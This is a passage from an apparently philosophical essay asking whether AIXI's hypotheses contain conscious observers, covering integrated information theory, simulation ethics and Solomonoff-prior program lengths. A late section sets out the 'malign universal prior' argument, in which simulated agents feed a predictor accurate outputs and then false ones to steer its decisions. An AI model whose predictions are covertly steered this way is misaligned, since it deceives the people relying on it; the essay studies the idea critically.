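If whether a computed observer is conscious depends on the hardware, the answer will be the same for every program the hardware runs. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) expects an ordinary computer to break down into parts without any meaningful causal structure, "regardless of the software". Murray Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises this feature of the theory and notes that it would apply even to a flawless simulation of a human brain.

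Suppose an ordinary computer approximates the universal mixture by dovetailing. One program prints zeros forever, and another computes a universe in which a civilisation rises and falls. On this theory, no inhabitant of any hypothesis feels anything. We don't need to examine either program to establish this, because the machine is the same collection of fragments whichever one it is running.

Different hardware could change this. According to *What we are is more than what we do*, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Supporters of the theory can therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion about replacing neurons with chips, and disagree with him only when he extends it from a brain of chips to a pattern in a computer's memory. A machine that built a separate physical circuit for each creature in a hypothesis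 might also contain conscious creatures, but AIXI's definition doesn't require such circuits.

The theory has consequences that many people find hard to accept. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that, under the theory, a large enough circuit for decoding Reed-Solomon codes, which correct errors in stored data, would be vastly more conscious than a human being, even though the circuit is simple. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal. Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness* (2025) describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machines, since it implies that engineers could straightforwardly design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness. The theory therefore allows a large error-correcting circuit to have rich experience even if a computed civilisation has none.

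Shanahan describes a system in which signals only travel forwards. It does exactly what a system with feedback does, using more parts, but it has no integrated information. Critics of integrated information theory conclude that no test of behaviour could show whether the theory is right about such a pair, because both systems would pass or fail together. This is known as the unfolding argument. Supporters reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does, so behaviour alone can't settle the question. They must then dismiss everything the inhabitants of a hypothesis say about their experiences, even though researchers rely on what people say about theirs when they test the theory on human brains.

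### The test against global workspace theory

In 2025 a large group of researchers published such a test, comparing integrated information theory with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across many regions. The comparison might seem to bear directly on premise 4 because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it appears possible to build the features that workspace theories require into conventional computers.

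In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. Supporters of each theory had agreed beforehand on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

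Supporters of integrated information theory expected brain activity reflecting the contents of experience to occur mainly at the back of the cortex and to last as long as the person saw a picture. Supporters of workspace theory expected the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to respond briefly when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared.

Both sides had some success. A computer could use the electrode recordings to identify whether someone was looking at a face or an object, with over 95 percent accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70 percent in the prefrontal cortex. But the prefrontal recordings did not reveal which way a face was turned, although people plainly saw this. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted response at both the beginning and the end of a picture. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as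 the picture lasted, as integrated information theory requires.

That theory failed on a different prediction, that regions at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised while someone looked at a picture. The researchers found only brief synchronisation. They regard this as the most direct challenge to the theory, because the theory identifies experience with the state of a connected network. But they acknowledge that they had few electrodes in the early visual areas, where the effect should have appeared. They declined to name a winner, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, concludes that neither central prediction survived intact.

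None of this settles whether a computer could be conscious. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical core of each theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain each theory applies. A supporter could give up the claim about the back of the cortex and keep the mathematics, which is what implies the verdict on computers. The experiment also compared different things that people consciously saw, rather than conscious beings with unconscious ones, and the question about a computed copy of a person is whether it is conscious at all.

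Future experiments on brains will have the same limitation. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, whose brains are also made of neurons. As *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) points out, such research can show where consciousness occurs in a brain, but not whether something other than a brain could support it. Even if the results fully supported workspace theory, a biological naturalist could still hold that the broadcasting has to happen in living tissue.

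### Whether AIXI itself would be conscious

In *Marcus Hutter*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman asked whether consciousness could emerge in something like AIXI. Hutter asked Fridman whether he thought Hutter was conscious. When Fridman said yes, Hutter pointed out that Fridman had inferred this from Hutter's behaviour and could never be sure of it. Hutter expects people to ascribe consciousness to AIXI in the same way if it behaves as conscious beings do, but says that this wouldn't answer whether it really is conscious. He guessed that children who grew attached to their Tamagotchi, a primitive electronic pet, would have called it conscious. He allowed that whether machines are really conscious could matter in practice, because it may decide whether they should have rights.

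Biological naturalists would say that AIXI is not conscious, because it isn't an organism. Integrated information theory also implies that AIXI is not conscious, because AIXI is a definition, and a definition has no components that act on one another. A real computer that approximated AIXI would have such components, but under the theory, whether it was conscious would depend on its wiring, not on the program it was running.

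Workspace theory doesn't fit AIXI very well either. A brain has to select some information for wider distribution because it can't process everything at once. AIXI's formula includes every hypothesis that agrees with the history, so a workspace would have nothing to select.

The neuroscientist Adam Safron has tried to combine these approaches in his integrated world modeling theory, which joins integrated information theory and global workspace theory with the free energy principle (*Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, 2022). He and several colleagues discuss AIXI in *AIXI, FEP-AI, and Integrated World Models*. In *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, Safron and Klimaj (2026) require a conscious system to have a model of its body and world that guides its actions and learns from their results quickly enough to affect its behaviour.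 They think an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right kind of feedback and enough grounding in a body.

AIXI partly meets Safron and Klimaj's conditions, since it acts and learns from the results. But AIXI is a formula, so nothing happens inside it at any speed, and its definition includes no body beyond a list of possible actions. The people in a hypothesis that computes our universe have arms and legs, and they catch themselves when they trip. They would come closer to meeting the conditions than AIXI does, as long as a computed body counts as a body.

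## The view that AIXI describes observers without creating them

One can accept that computed people would feel pain and still deny that AIXI creates any. Some who deny this think AIXI contains no observers because it is only a definition and nothing runs. Others think the observers are real but would exist even if nobody had ever thought of AIXI.

### A formula that runs nothing

The phrase "the total weight of all the fish in the sea" refers to a definite number, although nobody has weighed the fish. Similarly, AIXI's formula refers to the total weight of all the programs that would return certain observations, without running any of them.

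Hutter's account of AIXI fits this reading. In 2009 he wrote that the AI problem still lacked a good definition, and he suggested AIXI as a mathematical one. He compared it to quantum electrodynamics, which he called a complete theory of all chemical processes. Physicists can write down the equations of quantum electrodynamics without causing a chemical reaction.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) formally define AIXI as a policy, a function that pairs every possible history with an action. A function in this sense has no steps; for example, squaring pairs 3 with 9 whether or not anyone does the multiplication.

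Altair claimed that Solomonoff induction, taken literally, runs all algorithms. One reader of *Computation Hazards* objected that it is uncomputable, "so it's not a computation". The conclusion is right, but uncomputability isn't the reason. Solomonoff induction is a definition, and a definition specifies the correct answer without specifying how to find it. For example, the sum of the first million prime numbers is computable, but defining it doesn't carry out the addition.

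Cannell could agree with all of this, since he claims only that the universes exist if someone runs the search. The argument refutes the view that AIXI, as Hutter defines it, already contains observers, but it doesn't cover programs that approximate AIXI. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* points out that a computable approximation would be a physical object, which would have to get its answers somehow. Premise 3, that evaluating a hypothesis means computing it, therefore depends on whether anything could give AIXI's answers without computing the universes.

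### An oracle that simply answers

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers a certain kind of question in a single step, with no account of how it does so. Suppose an oracle, given the history so far, returned the exact probability that AIXI assigns to each possible next observation. Would it have computed any universes to do so?

By stipulation, AIXI goes through no intermediate steps in which anyone could live, so it has not created any observers. This stipulation may seem to avoid the problem unfairly, because the right probabilities depend on what the inhabitants of the hypotheses do, and so something must seemingly have worked out their lives.

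A small example shows that correct answers don't require this. Suppose AIXI lives for ten cycles, with two possible actions and two possible replies from the environment in each cycle. It has received no replies before its first action, one of two possible replies before its second, one of four possible pairs before its third, and so on. That makes 1,023 possible situations, so a list of 1,023 actions, one for each situation, covers everything AIXI could do. (The proof that AIXI is uncomputable requires an agent with an unlimited future. For any finite list, there is a program that prints it, though no general method finds the right list.) Someone could write such a list by tossing a coin for each entry. The chance of getting every entry right is tiny, but if it happened, an agent that followed the list would do exactly what AIXI would do, even though its choices came only from coin tosses.

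No luck is necessary if one may also choose the universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, every policy is the one AIXI would follow under some universal mixture. They start with an ordinary mixture and add one heavily weighted hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves as the ordinary mixture predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but the agent never receives another reward once it departs from that policy. AIXI then always does best by following the policy. The new mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, including all the inhabited ones. Yet the chosen policy might be to press the same button in every cycle, and we would have no reason to look for civilisations inside a device that did that.

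Leike and Hutter meant this result as a criticism of AIXI, because it shows that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of machine. The result also shows that a device can make the same choices as AIXI without containing anything that corresponds to the hypotheses on which AIXI bases them.

A device that reliably gave the right probabilities for a world like ours would be harder to dismiss. If a person in one of its hypotheses were about to multiply two large numbers in front of the camera, the device would have to take account of the product in advance. One can reply that the product was already settled, just as the digits of π were settled before anyone calculated them. That is a good answer for an imaginary oracle, but it doesn't explain how a working one would get the product.

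The science fiction writer Greg Egan considers a similar shortcut in *The Dust Theory*, a set of questions and answers about his 1994 novel *Permutation City*. In the novel, a character runs a computer model of himself out of order, jumping ten seconds ahead and then computing the seconds in between backwards. Egan admits that this would almost certainly be impossible, because nobody could find the later state of a simulated brain and body without first computing thousands of earlier states.

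Some shortcuts do exist. Hashlife, an algorithm for the Game of Life, stores what happened to a block of cells and reuses the result whenever the same block reappears, which sometimes lets it skip enormous numbers of steps. Egan doubts that anything similar would work efficiently for a simulated human body, since patterns in the Game of Life that carry out complex computations are unlikely to benefit from Hashlife.

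In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr argues that the inhabitants of a Hashlife universe couldn't notice the skipped steps, because the rules of their universe stay the same. But some universes provably reach a known final state, and a programmer could jump straight to it, skipping the lives of all the inhabitants. Regehr thinks this differs from Hashlife only in degree. So perhaps Hashlife is unsuitable for simulating self-aware creatures, or simulations don't need to be run at all.

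However, the two jumps differ in kind, because Hashlife reuses the results of steps the computer has already carried out, whereas a forecast of the final state needs no facts about the inhabitants. A predictor for AIXI couldn't ignore the inhabitants in this way if they affected what the camera saw. The oracle therefore shows that giving AIXI's answers doesn't by definition require computing universes, but not that any real machine could give them without doing so.

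### Programs or probabilities

One can also write the universal mixture as a weighted sum over probability distributions, which leaves out the inner workings of programs. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that this sum and the sum over programs define exactly the same set of priors.

Their proof uses the fact that every program for the universal machine consists of a code that names some Turing machine, followed by the input for that machine. Suppose the code 110 names a machine that copies its input. If the data are 01, the sum over programs includes 11001, which has five digits and therefore a weight of 1/32. The sum over distributions includes the copying machine's distribution. Given random coin flips as input, this machine prints 01 a quarter of the time. Its three-digit code gives it a weight of 1/8, so it contributes 1/8 × 1/4, which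 is again 1/32. Grouping all the programs by the machine they name turns one sum into the other:

$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

Here $I(i)$ is the code that names the machine $T_i$, and $\lambda_{T_i}(x)$ is the probability that this machine prints output beginning with $x$ when its input comes from coin flips. Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that every universal mixture of distributions is Solomonoff's prior for some universal machine. Leike and Hutter give both forms for AIXI, with actions included. They note that for a single fixed machine the two usual formulas are equivalent but may not give exactly equal numbers.

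A distribution only assigns probabilities to strings of data. It has no work tape and doesn't pass through a series of states, so an observer couldn't exist inside it. If AIXI can be written using either a distribution or programs that run on a work tape, the observers on the tape begin to look like a product of the notation.

This is a good reply to someone who finds observers in AIXI just by reading the formula. But a description can leave out what goes on inside the thing it describes. A psychologist could describe a person entirely by the probability of each response to each stimulus, and the person would still have thoughts and headaches.

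The sum over distributions also depends on machines. Wood and colleagues use the theorem that a distribution belongs in the sum exactly when some Turing machine generates it from coin flips, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Anyone who approximated the sum's probabilities by dovetailing would run the same programs whichever form of the sum they started from.

Many machines generate the same distribution, and a calculation needs only one of them. If one machine computed a universe full of people and another produced the same probabilities without computing any people, a programmer could choose the second. However, no general procedure can tell whether two machines generate the same distribution, and the proof does not guarantee that an alternative without people exists.

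Switching to a different prior wouldn't obviously help either. Wood and colleagues show that some priors that aren't universal mixtures still satisfy the condition behind Solomonoff's guarantee of good prediction. Their example sets the first digit's probabilities by hand and bases the rest on an existing universal prior. If that existing prior were Solomonoff's, a computer would still have to handle the same programs from the second digit on.

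### Universes that exist anyway

Another reader of *Computation Hazards*, Viliam_Bur, argued that if simulated people are real, they already exist somewhere in the multiverse, whether or not we simulate them. Altair pictured a simulation as creating a copy, but Viliam_Bur preferred to picture it as "looking through a window".

A reader called Pentashagon defended this view with an argument about Turing machines. The starting state of a machine and its tape is given, and each state determines the next, so every later state is fixed before the machine runs. If the machine simulates a conscious being, those states include everything the being will ever feel. Running the machine therefore shows us what happens but changes nothing for the being.

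Pentashagon is right that the states are settled, but concluding that somebody feels something in them requires a further assumption. The result of a chess game between two fixed programs is also settled before they play, yet most people would say the game hasn't happened yet.

The physicist Max Tegmark supplies the missing assumption in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), where he proposes that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing. A mathematical structure is a collection of abstract entities with relations between them. Tegmark holds that our universe is one such structure, that all the others exist just as physically, and that any self-aware being in a structure will perceive a physically real world around it. Simulations are a special case of mathematical structures, so if Tegmark is right, every universe among AIXI's hypotheses already exists.

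Tegmark also argues that a computer would not need to run a universe step by step, because physics lets us regard a universe as an unchanging four-dimensional block of space and time. A computer could store the whole block without computing anything. The laws of physics would compress the data so well that the complete description would probably fit on a memory stick. It seems absurd to Tegmark that whether a universe is real could depend on whether this stick exists.

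*The Tao of It and Bit* (2013) argues that the meaning of a string of digits depends on the language used to read it, and that any universe could be described by the single digit 0 in some language. That language would then need to be described in another language, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the memory stick makes a universe real, but less of a problem for Tegmark, who thinks the universe would exist without the stick.

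Other critics reject Tegmark's starting point. A blog post, *Mathematical Universe* (2007), gives the example of an electron and the wavefunction that describes it. If someone takes the electron away, we can still write down the wavefunction, but this doesn't give us an electron. Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, accepts that the physical world matches a mathematical structure part for part, but distinguishes this from Tegmark's claim that the world is that structure. Tegmark makes the stronger claim because it would otherwise be a mystery why some structures exist physically and others don't. One can find this mystery uncomfortable without thinking that it proves anything.

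### Egan's dust

Computers matter even less under the Dust Theory in the novel *Permutation City*. According to the theory, a simulated person's experiences don't depend on the order in which a computer produces his states, or on where those states are. Any states that fit together into a mind are enough, even if they are scattered through the universe like dust. A character named Paul hires a programmer, Maria, to design the seed of a biosphere for the Autoverse, a virtual world with simple laws of its own. According to Egan (2007), all the computers in the novel's world together could not run an Autoverse large enough for the seed to flourish, but this doesn't matter if the Dust Theory is true.

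Egan takes the Dust Theory "not very seriously", although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers suggested that a sequence of states is conscious only if each state really causes the next. He replies that, under the theory, causation is nothing more than the correlations between states.

He himself objects on empirical grounds that our universe is far more orderly than it would need to be to contain observers with a lasting sense of their own existence. If every arrangement of dust that contained such observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a lawful world by billions to one. We should then expect to see chaos, but we don't.

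Viliam_Bur suggested a possible answer based on Solomonoff's prior: all universes exist, but simpler ones "exist more", with each extra bit of description halving the amount. Lawful universes have short descriptions, so most observers, weighted in this way, would find themselves in one. But Solomonoff used these weights to say how strongly a predictor should expect something, whereas Viliam_Bur uses them to say how real things are, and he admits that he isn't sure what existing more or less would mean. The order we observe gives his idea some support, but it gives at least as much to the simpler idea that only one universe exists.

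### Whether running a mind makes a difference

A computer that simulates another universe receives nothing from it, unlike a window, which lets in light from the other side. The computer has to work out every event itself. If computing an observer's life is enough for consciousness, as premise 4 says, this computation would produce a conscious observer even if no other universe existed. The window view therefore can't show that the computer contains no conscious observer. At most, it shows that running the program adds nothing to a life that already exists.

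Kochanski, in *On Not Simulating a Universe*, holds that it makes no difference to the inhabitants of a simulation whether anyone ever runs it. *The mathematical universe*, an online essay with the same title as Tegmark's paper, says that torturing a million identical simulations is the same as torturing one, and asks whether torturing one is then the same as torturing none. This doesn't follow, because running the first simulation could matter even if running identical copies adds nothing.

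Critics of the window view usually object that it makes running a mind in agony morally equal to not running it. Viliam_Bur accepts this and says that refusing to simulate suffering helps no more than closing your eyes to it. Pentashagon also sees no inherent danger in any particular simulation, and worries only about how it might affect us.

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepts the result most openly. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), he holds that simulations let us view worlds that exist independently, as Plato thought numbers do. He concludes that creating a sealed simulation of people writhing in pain is not necessarily more wicked than writing a novel with unhappy characters. Such a simulation could still do harm if it warped the people who watched it, or if the tortured minds escaped into data networks or physical bodies.

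Moravec extends this reasoning beyond simulations. He says that people in the street are also no more real than characters in a book, and that hurting them is worse because the consequences spread irreversibly into our own future. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the premises. It doesn't prove them false, but anyone who is more confident that torture adds suffering than that all mathematical structures exist has good grounds for giving up the second belief.

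Egan rejects Moravec's conclusion, although he recommends the essay and calls its ideas essentially identical to the Dust Theory. His biggest regret about *Permutation City* is its uncritical treatment of evolving intelligent life in the Autoverse. He came to think that anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient creatures would struggle and die along the way. This judgement makes sense only if running the Autoverse causes suffering that would not otherwise occur.

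A defender of the window could try to agree with Egan by saying that a universe exists more when someone runs it. Tegmark raises this possibility and leaves it open. With Viliam_Bur's weights, however, running a universe might add almost nothing. Suppose people in a universe with a 300-bit program run a universe with a 100-bit program a thousand times. Even if each run added the full weight of the universe it took place in, the thousand runs would increase the simulated universe's weight by less than one part in $10^{57}$. Running a universe would matter much more if its simulators had designed a complicated starting state for it, since most of its weight might then come from their runs. Strangely, how wrong it was to run a tortured mind would then depend on the length of the shortest program for its world.

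## Whether the hypotheses that carry weight are whole universes

The length of a program also determines how much a hypothesis counts in AIXI's predictions. Premise 1, that the universal mixture includes every computable universe, would be true even if whole universes made up a tiny part of the mixture and AIXI's predictions came almost entirely from crude rules of thumb. AIXI's world-model would then be inhabited only in a technical sense. Whether it is inhabited in a stronger sense depends on how long the program for a universe is compared with competing programs, and on how much data AIXI has seen.

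### Laws, a starting state and a locator

In his work on theories of everything, Hutter describes how to get predictions out of a computed universe. One program, q, contains the laws of physics and a starting state, such as the state at the big bang, and writes out the history of the universe as a string of digits. A second program, the locator s, reads this string and picks out what one observer perceives.

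*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes the locator as the part that extracts our subjective experience from the computed universe. Hutter's definition requires less. He uses a video camera instead of a human observer to avoid disputes about human observers. The locator s only has to return the digits that the camera records, which it could do even if nobody in the universe had any experiences.

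Hutter compares theories by the combined length of q and s, because a short q is little use if s has to be enormous. He gives the example of writing the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) to get the endless string 11011100... A tiny program prints this string, which contains a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But specifying where the record starts takes about as many digits as writing it out, so the program predicts nothing even though it describes our universe perfectly.

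For known physics, the balance is much better. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The locator could number every star that has ever existed in order of formation and give the Sun's number, which takes about 75 bits. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111 bits.

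This figure is surely too low. To number the stars, planets or people, a program must first recognise them in the raw state of the universe. It must also turn the electric charges in a camera into digits in the right order. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu expects that picking out one person's typing from a computed universe would be very complicated, but he thinks computing the universe and finding the typing in it might still be the shortest way to predict the typing. A program that computed only the Earth would need a shorter locator but a much longer starting state, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is. Computing the extra galaxies doesn't reduce the weight of a whole-universe program, because Solomonoff's prior, unlike some alternatives, has no penalty for running time.

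### When a universe becomes the shorter description

The alternatives to whole-universe hypotheses include direct models of the sensory stream, which predict the next digits from patterns in the earlier ones. A direct model might predict that each camera image will closely resemble the last, without computing anything the camera is pointed at.

Hutter gives a small example of how such a rival can lose. He takes the first 28 binary digits of π. Describing them as coin tosses takes one bit per digit. A program that calculates π is longer than the coin-toss description of a short string, but its length stays the same however many digits follow, so it becomes the shorter description once the string is long enough.

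Here is an illustration with invented numbers for AIXI. Suppose that a whole-universe hypothesis takes 11,000 bits, including the locator, and gets every observation right. A direct model takes only 1,000 bits, but it gives the correct digit a probability of about 99.3 percent each time, which adds 0.01 bit to its cost for every bit observed. After n observed bits, the two descriptions are equally long when

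$$1{,}000 + 0.01\,n = 11{,}000, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

After half a million bits, the direct model takes 6,000 bits and outweighs the universe by a factor of $2^{5{,}000}$. After a million bits, the two have equal weight. A thousand bits later, the universe has 1,024 times the weight of the direct model, and after two million bits it has $2^{10{,}000}$ times the weight. A video camera can produce a million bits in about a second, so on these numbers AIXI would soon rely almost entirely on the whole universe.

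The result depends on why the direct model makes errors. If they come from real chance, such as quantum noise in the camera's sensor, a program for the universe can't predict the noise either. Hutter therefore adds a third term to the length of a theory that involves chance:

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s) + |\log_2 P(o)|$$

Here P(o) is the probability that the theory gives to the observations. If both hypotheses need 0.01 bit for each observed bit, the direct model stays ahead by a factor of $2^{10{,}000}$ for ever. If the universe needs 0.004 bit and the direct model still needs 0.01, the universe catches up after about 1.7 million bits. The direct model's errors therefore favour the universe hypothesis only if that hypothesis would avoid them.

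Chance events far from the camera, such as a star exploding in another galaxy, don't lower P(o), because P(o) is the total probability of all histories in which the camera records the same digits. A whole-universe hypothesis that involves chance is therefore a family of sampling programs, each with its own random digits, so the inhabitants of that galaxy may survive in one history and die in another.

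The example also assumes that the direct model never improves. Suppose it learns, so that each new digit adds 100 bits divided by the number of digits seen so far. Its total code length is then only about 2,400 bits after a million digits, and it reaches 11,000 bits only after more than $10^{43}$ digits. The universe would still have the shorter total code length eventually, but long after any camera had stopped working.

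Two readers of *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagreed about how well such learners would do. One thought that a general learning program that had arrived at the right theory would almost never be the shortest program for running it. The other replied that the program for a moderately complex world can easily be longer than the program for a learner. Both points are correct, because a short learner has to get the missing information from its mistakes, which lower its weight. A learner might still do well for a very long time by finding regularities in the images without finding the laws behind them.

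Such a learner could still contain observers. A direct model that reliably predicted what someone would write on a blackboard might compute much of what goes on in that person's head, without computing a universe around it.

### What good prediction leaves open

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that the universal mixture will predict well. A short derivation shows why this doesn't imply that the mixture will find the true universe.

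One can measure each error by the number of bits in $-\log_2$ of the probability that the mixture gave to the digit that came. A probability of 1 gives an error of zero, a half gives one bit, and 1/1,024 gives ten bits. The probabilities of successive digits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, so the errors add up to $-\log_2$ of that probability. If a program p prints the string, its weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is part of M, and M can't be smaller than that. Therefore, for data of any length n,

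$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 M(x_t \mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1}) \;=\; -\log_2 M(x_1\ldots x_n) \;\le\; \ell(p).$$

If the universe in the example keeps matching the data, the total error never exceeds 11,000 bits. After 100 million digits, the average error is at most 0.00011 bits per digit. The earlier bound on squared errors follows from this one.

The derivation uses only p's length and output. It doesn't require that p's weight ever becomes large, and p could compute its output in any way. Suppose someone takes the direct model and adds a routine that computes a civilisation in the Game of Life on a work tape, without printing any of it. The longer program makes the same predictions as the original, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the routine takes 150 bits, the longer program always has about one part in $10^{45}$ of the original's weight.

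Every hypothesis that fits AIXI's data therefore has counterparts that contain inhabitants and fit equally well, so AIXI can never rule out that its data come from a program with inhabitants, even if the data are all zeros. But these counterparts have so little weight that their existence is almost no evidence about what AIXI's best hypotheses contain. To determine that, one has to compare program lengths, because two programs with the same output predict equally well.

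Hutter accepts something like this about human knowledge too. He treats the string of observations as the only thing an observer has, and everything else as a construction on top of it. He does suggest that if the best pair of programs has a non-trivial q, one might take this as evidence of an objective world. This argument relies on the pair being short, since a plain list of the observations would fit them just as well.

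The bound also allows occasional bad mistakes. The mixture could give a thousand of the digits that occur a probability of only 1 in 2,048 each without exceeding a total of 11,000 bits, and the theorem doesn't restrict when this happens. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader used a bound of this kind to argue that a simplified version of Solomonoff's method would behave sensibly. Another replied that a hypothesis containing an intelligent agent could predict correctly for as long as the agent liked, then make a false prediction when that served the agent's goals.

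### Simple universes with intelligent inhabitants

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in a 2016 blog post, and Xu later set out the argument in more detail. The argument gives a separate reason to expect inhabited universes among the hypotheses that carry weight, because some other universe could have a short program even if AIXI's own universe does not.

Xu estimates how short it could be. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different programming languages, and a friend of Xu's thinks the 6-byte version contains only about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that an eight-by-eight starting pattern would be enough for intelligent life to develop, which adds 8 bytes. Specifying which cell to read and how often adds perhaps 2 more. He rounds the total to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives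 a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Even the upper end, 8,000 bits, is shorter than the whole-universe hypothesis in the illustration above.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu notes that a pattern of ten cells can grow without limit, and in a variant of the game a pattern of twelve cells copies itself. Growing and copying fall far short of intelligence, and Xu says he is no expert. His choice of the shortest code is also open to question. He defends it by saying that the inhabitants could concentrate on people whose universal machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short program. For an AIXI with a given machine, the 96-byte version might be the right one, and its extra 92 bytes would divide the universe's weight by $2^{736}$.

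A short program is also useless if its output contradicts the data. A cell in the Game of Life that turns on and off arbitrarily won't match the images from AIXI's camera for long. Christiano and Xu answer that the inhabitants of such a universe might make a cell match on purpose. They could work out that someone in another universe may be using Solomonoff's prior, simulate that person's world, and write the resulting observations into whichever cell the locator is likely to read. Christiano and Xu conclude that intelligent beings in simple universes could influence the predictions of anyone who used the prior to make important decisions. If they are right, a hypothesis of this kind would contain both the people running the simulation and the people in it.

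Such a hypothesis has to compete with the one that computes AIXI's own universe and then locates the camera. It may have an advantage because the inhabitants would simulate only the places that interest them. Xu guesses that they would care about one universal machine in a million to a billion, and about one decision in a thousand. By ignoring everything else, they could give the remaining cases 10⁹ to 10¹² times as much weight, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits of program length. This alone wouldn't offset the 128 bits needed to specify their universe. They must also need a shorter locator, because they already know that the observer is on an inhabited planet and is making a decision.

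Wyeth reduces the dispute to much the same comparison. He asks whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to specify than a pointer to the right planet and predictor in ours, and he can't tell. Hutter's 111 bits for picking out a person and Xu's 128 bits for a simple universe would make the two nearly equal, but both figures leave out so much that the closeness means very little.

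Wyeth notes that life also has to evolve fairly early in the simulators' universe, because pointing to a very late time may take a lot of extra code. Xu's reply to a similar objection is that some huge numbers have very short descriptions, so a program can easily begin reading at a late step. The simulators also have to want influence over other universes enough to spend a great deal of computing on it, when they could use the same computers for something they care about at home. Xu accepts that this might put them off, though in a universe with far more computing power than ours, the effort might use only a tiny share of it.

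*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the more basic objection that the simulators can't compute the universal mixture, so they can study only the computable methods that people might use instead. People want answers in a reasonable time, so those methods will favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it produces anything is about as slow as a program can be. The simulators could therefore influence the universal mixture, which they couldn't understand, but not the methods they could study. If they tried to simulate a world in which someone was running a program for their own universe, that copy of their universe would always lag behind them, and by the time it reached the moment when someone read its output, that moment would be far in their own past.

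One reader replied that a rough understanding is enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a second government and nine more experts. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but probably doesn't work in practice. He adds that a hypothesis in which simulators interfere at important moments loses weight each time such a moment passes without interference.

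Even if all of this failed, AIXI could still give most of its weight to an inhabited universe, because the hypothesis that computes AIXI's own universe would remain. Christiano and Xu's argument matters most if that hypothesis is very long. Their opponents can accept that simple universes have inhabitants and deny only that those inhabitants would ever produce AIXI's data.

### Where AIXI meets its hypotheses

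A review published with Xu's post traces the problem to how agents like AIXI represent themselves. Such an agent's hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, so each hypothesis about a universe needs a locator to explain why the data come from this camera and not another. Wyeth makes the related point that Solomonoff's prior doesn't include the information that the predictor is running on a computer, so it doesn't specifically favor locators that point to a robot over ones that point to the inside of a star.

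AIXI's actions need a second connection to the universe. Hutter's camera only provides observations, but a hypothesis in AIXI's mixture also receives actions on the tape that the two machines share. A whole-universe hypothesis must therefore specify where those actions take effect, perhaps at the motor of a robot's arm. At that one place, the tape determines what happens instead of the laws of physics.

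Suppose an engineer inside such a universe traces the wires back from the arm. She can't find AIXI at the other end, because AIXI is uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contain it. She might find a computer that usually makes the same choices as AIXI, but the hypothesis would have to override the computer's signal whenever the two differed. To her this would look like a small, persistent violation of the laws of physics. AIXI's best hypothesis about a world like ours is therefore a universe very like ours, except that input from outside the universe controls the arm.

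*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, describes agents without this opening. AIXI's hypotheses cover only its environment. The new agents' hypotheses cover both the environment and the agent, so they predict their own actions as well as their observations. Exact self-prediction runs into the contradiction that makes AIXI uncomputable, because an agent that could compute its own choices exactly could also do the opposite. The framework avoids the contradiction with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It may answer at random when any fixed answer would be contradictory. The oracle lets the agents' hypotheses include universes that contain other agents of the same kind.

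This changes how the agents behave. In one standard puzzle, two identical agents must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world betrays its twin, but the new agents cooperate because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the twin will do.

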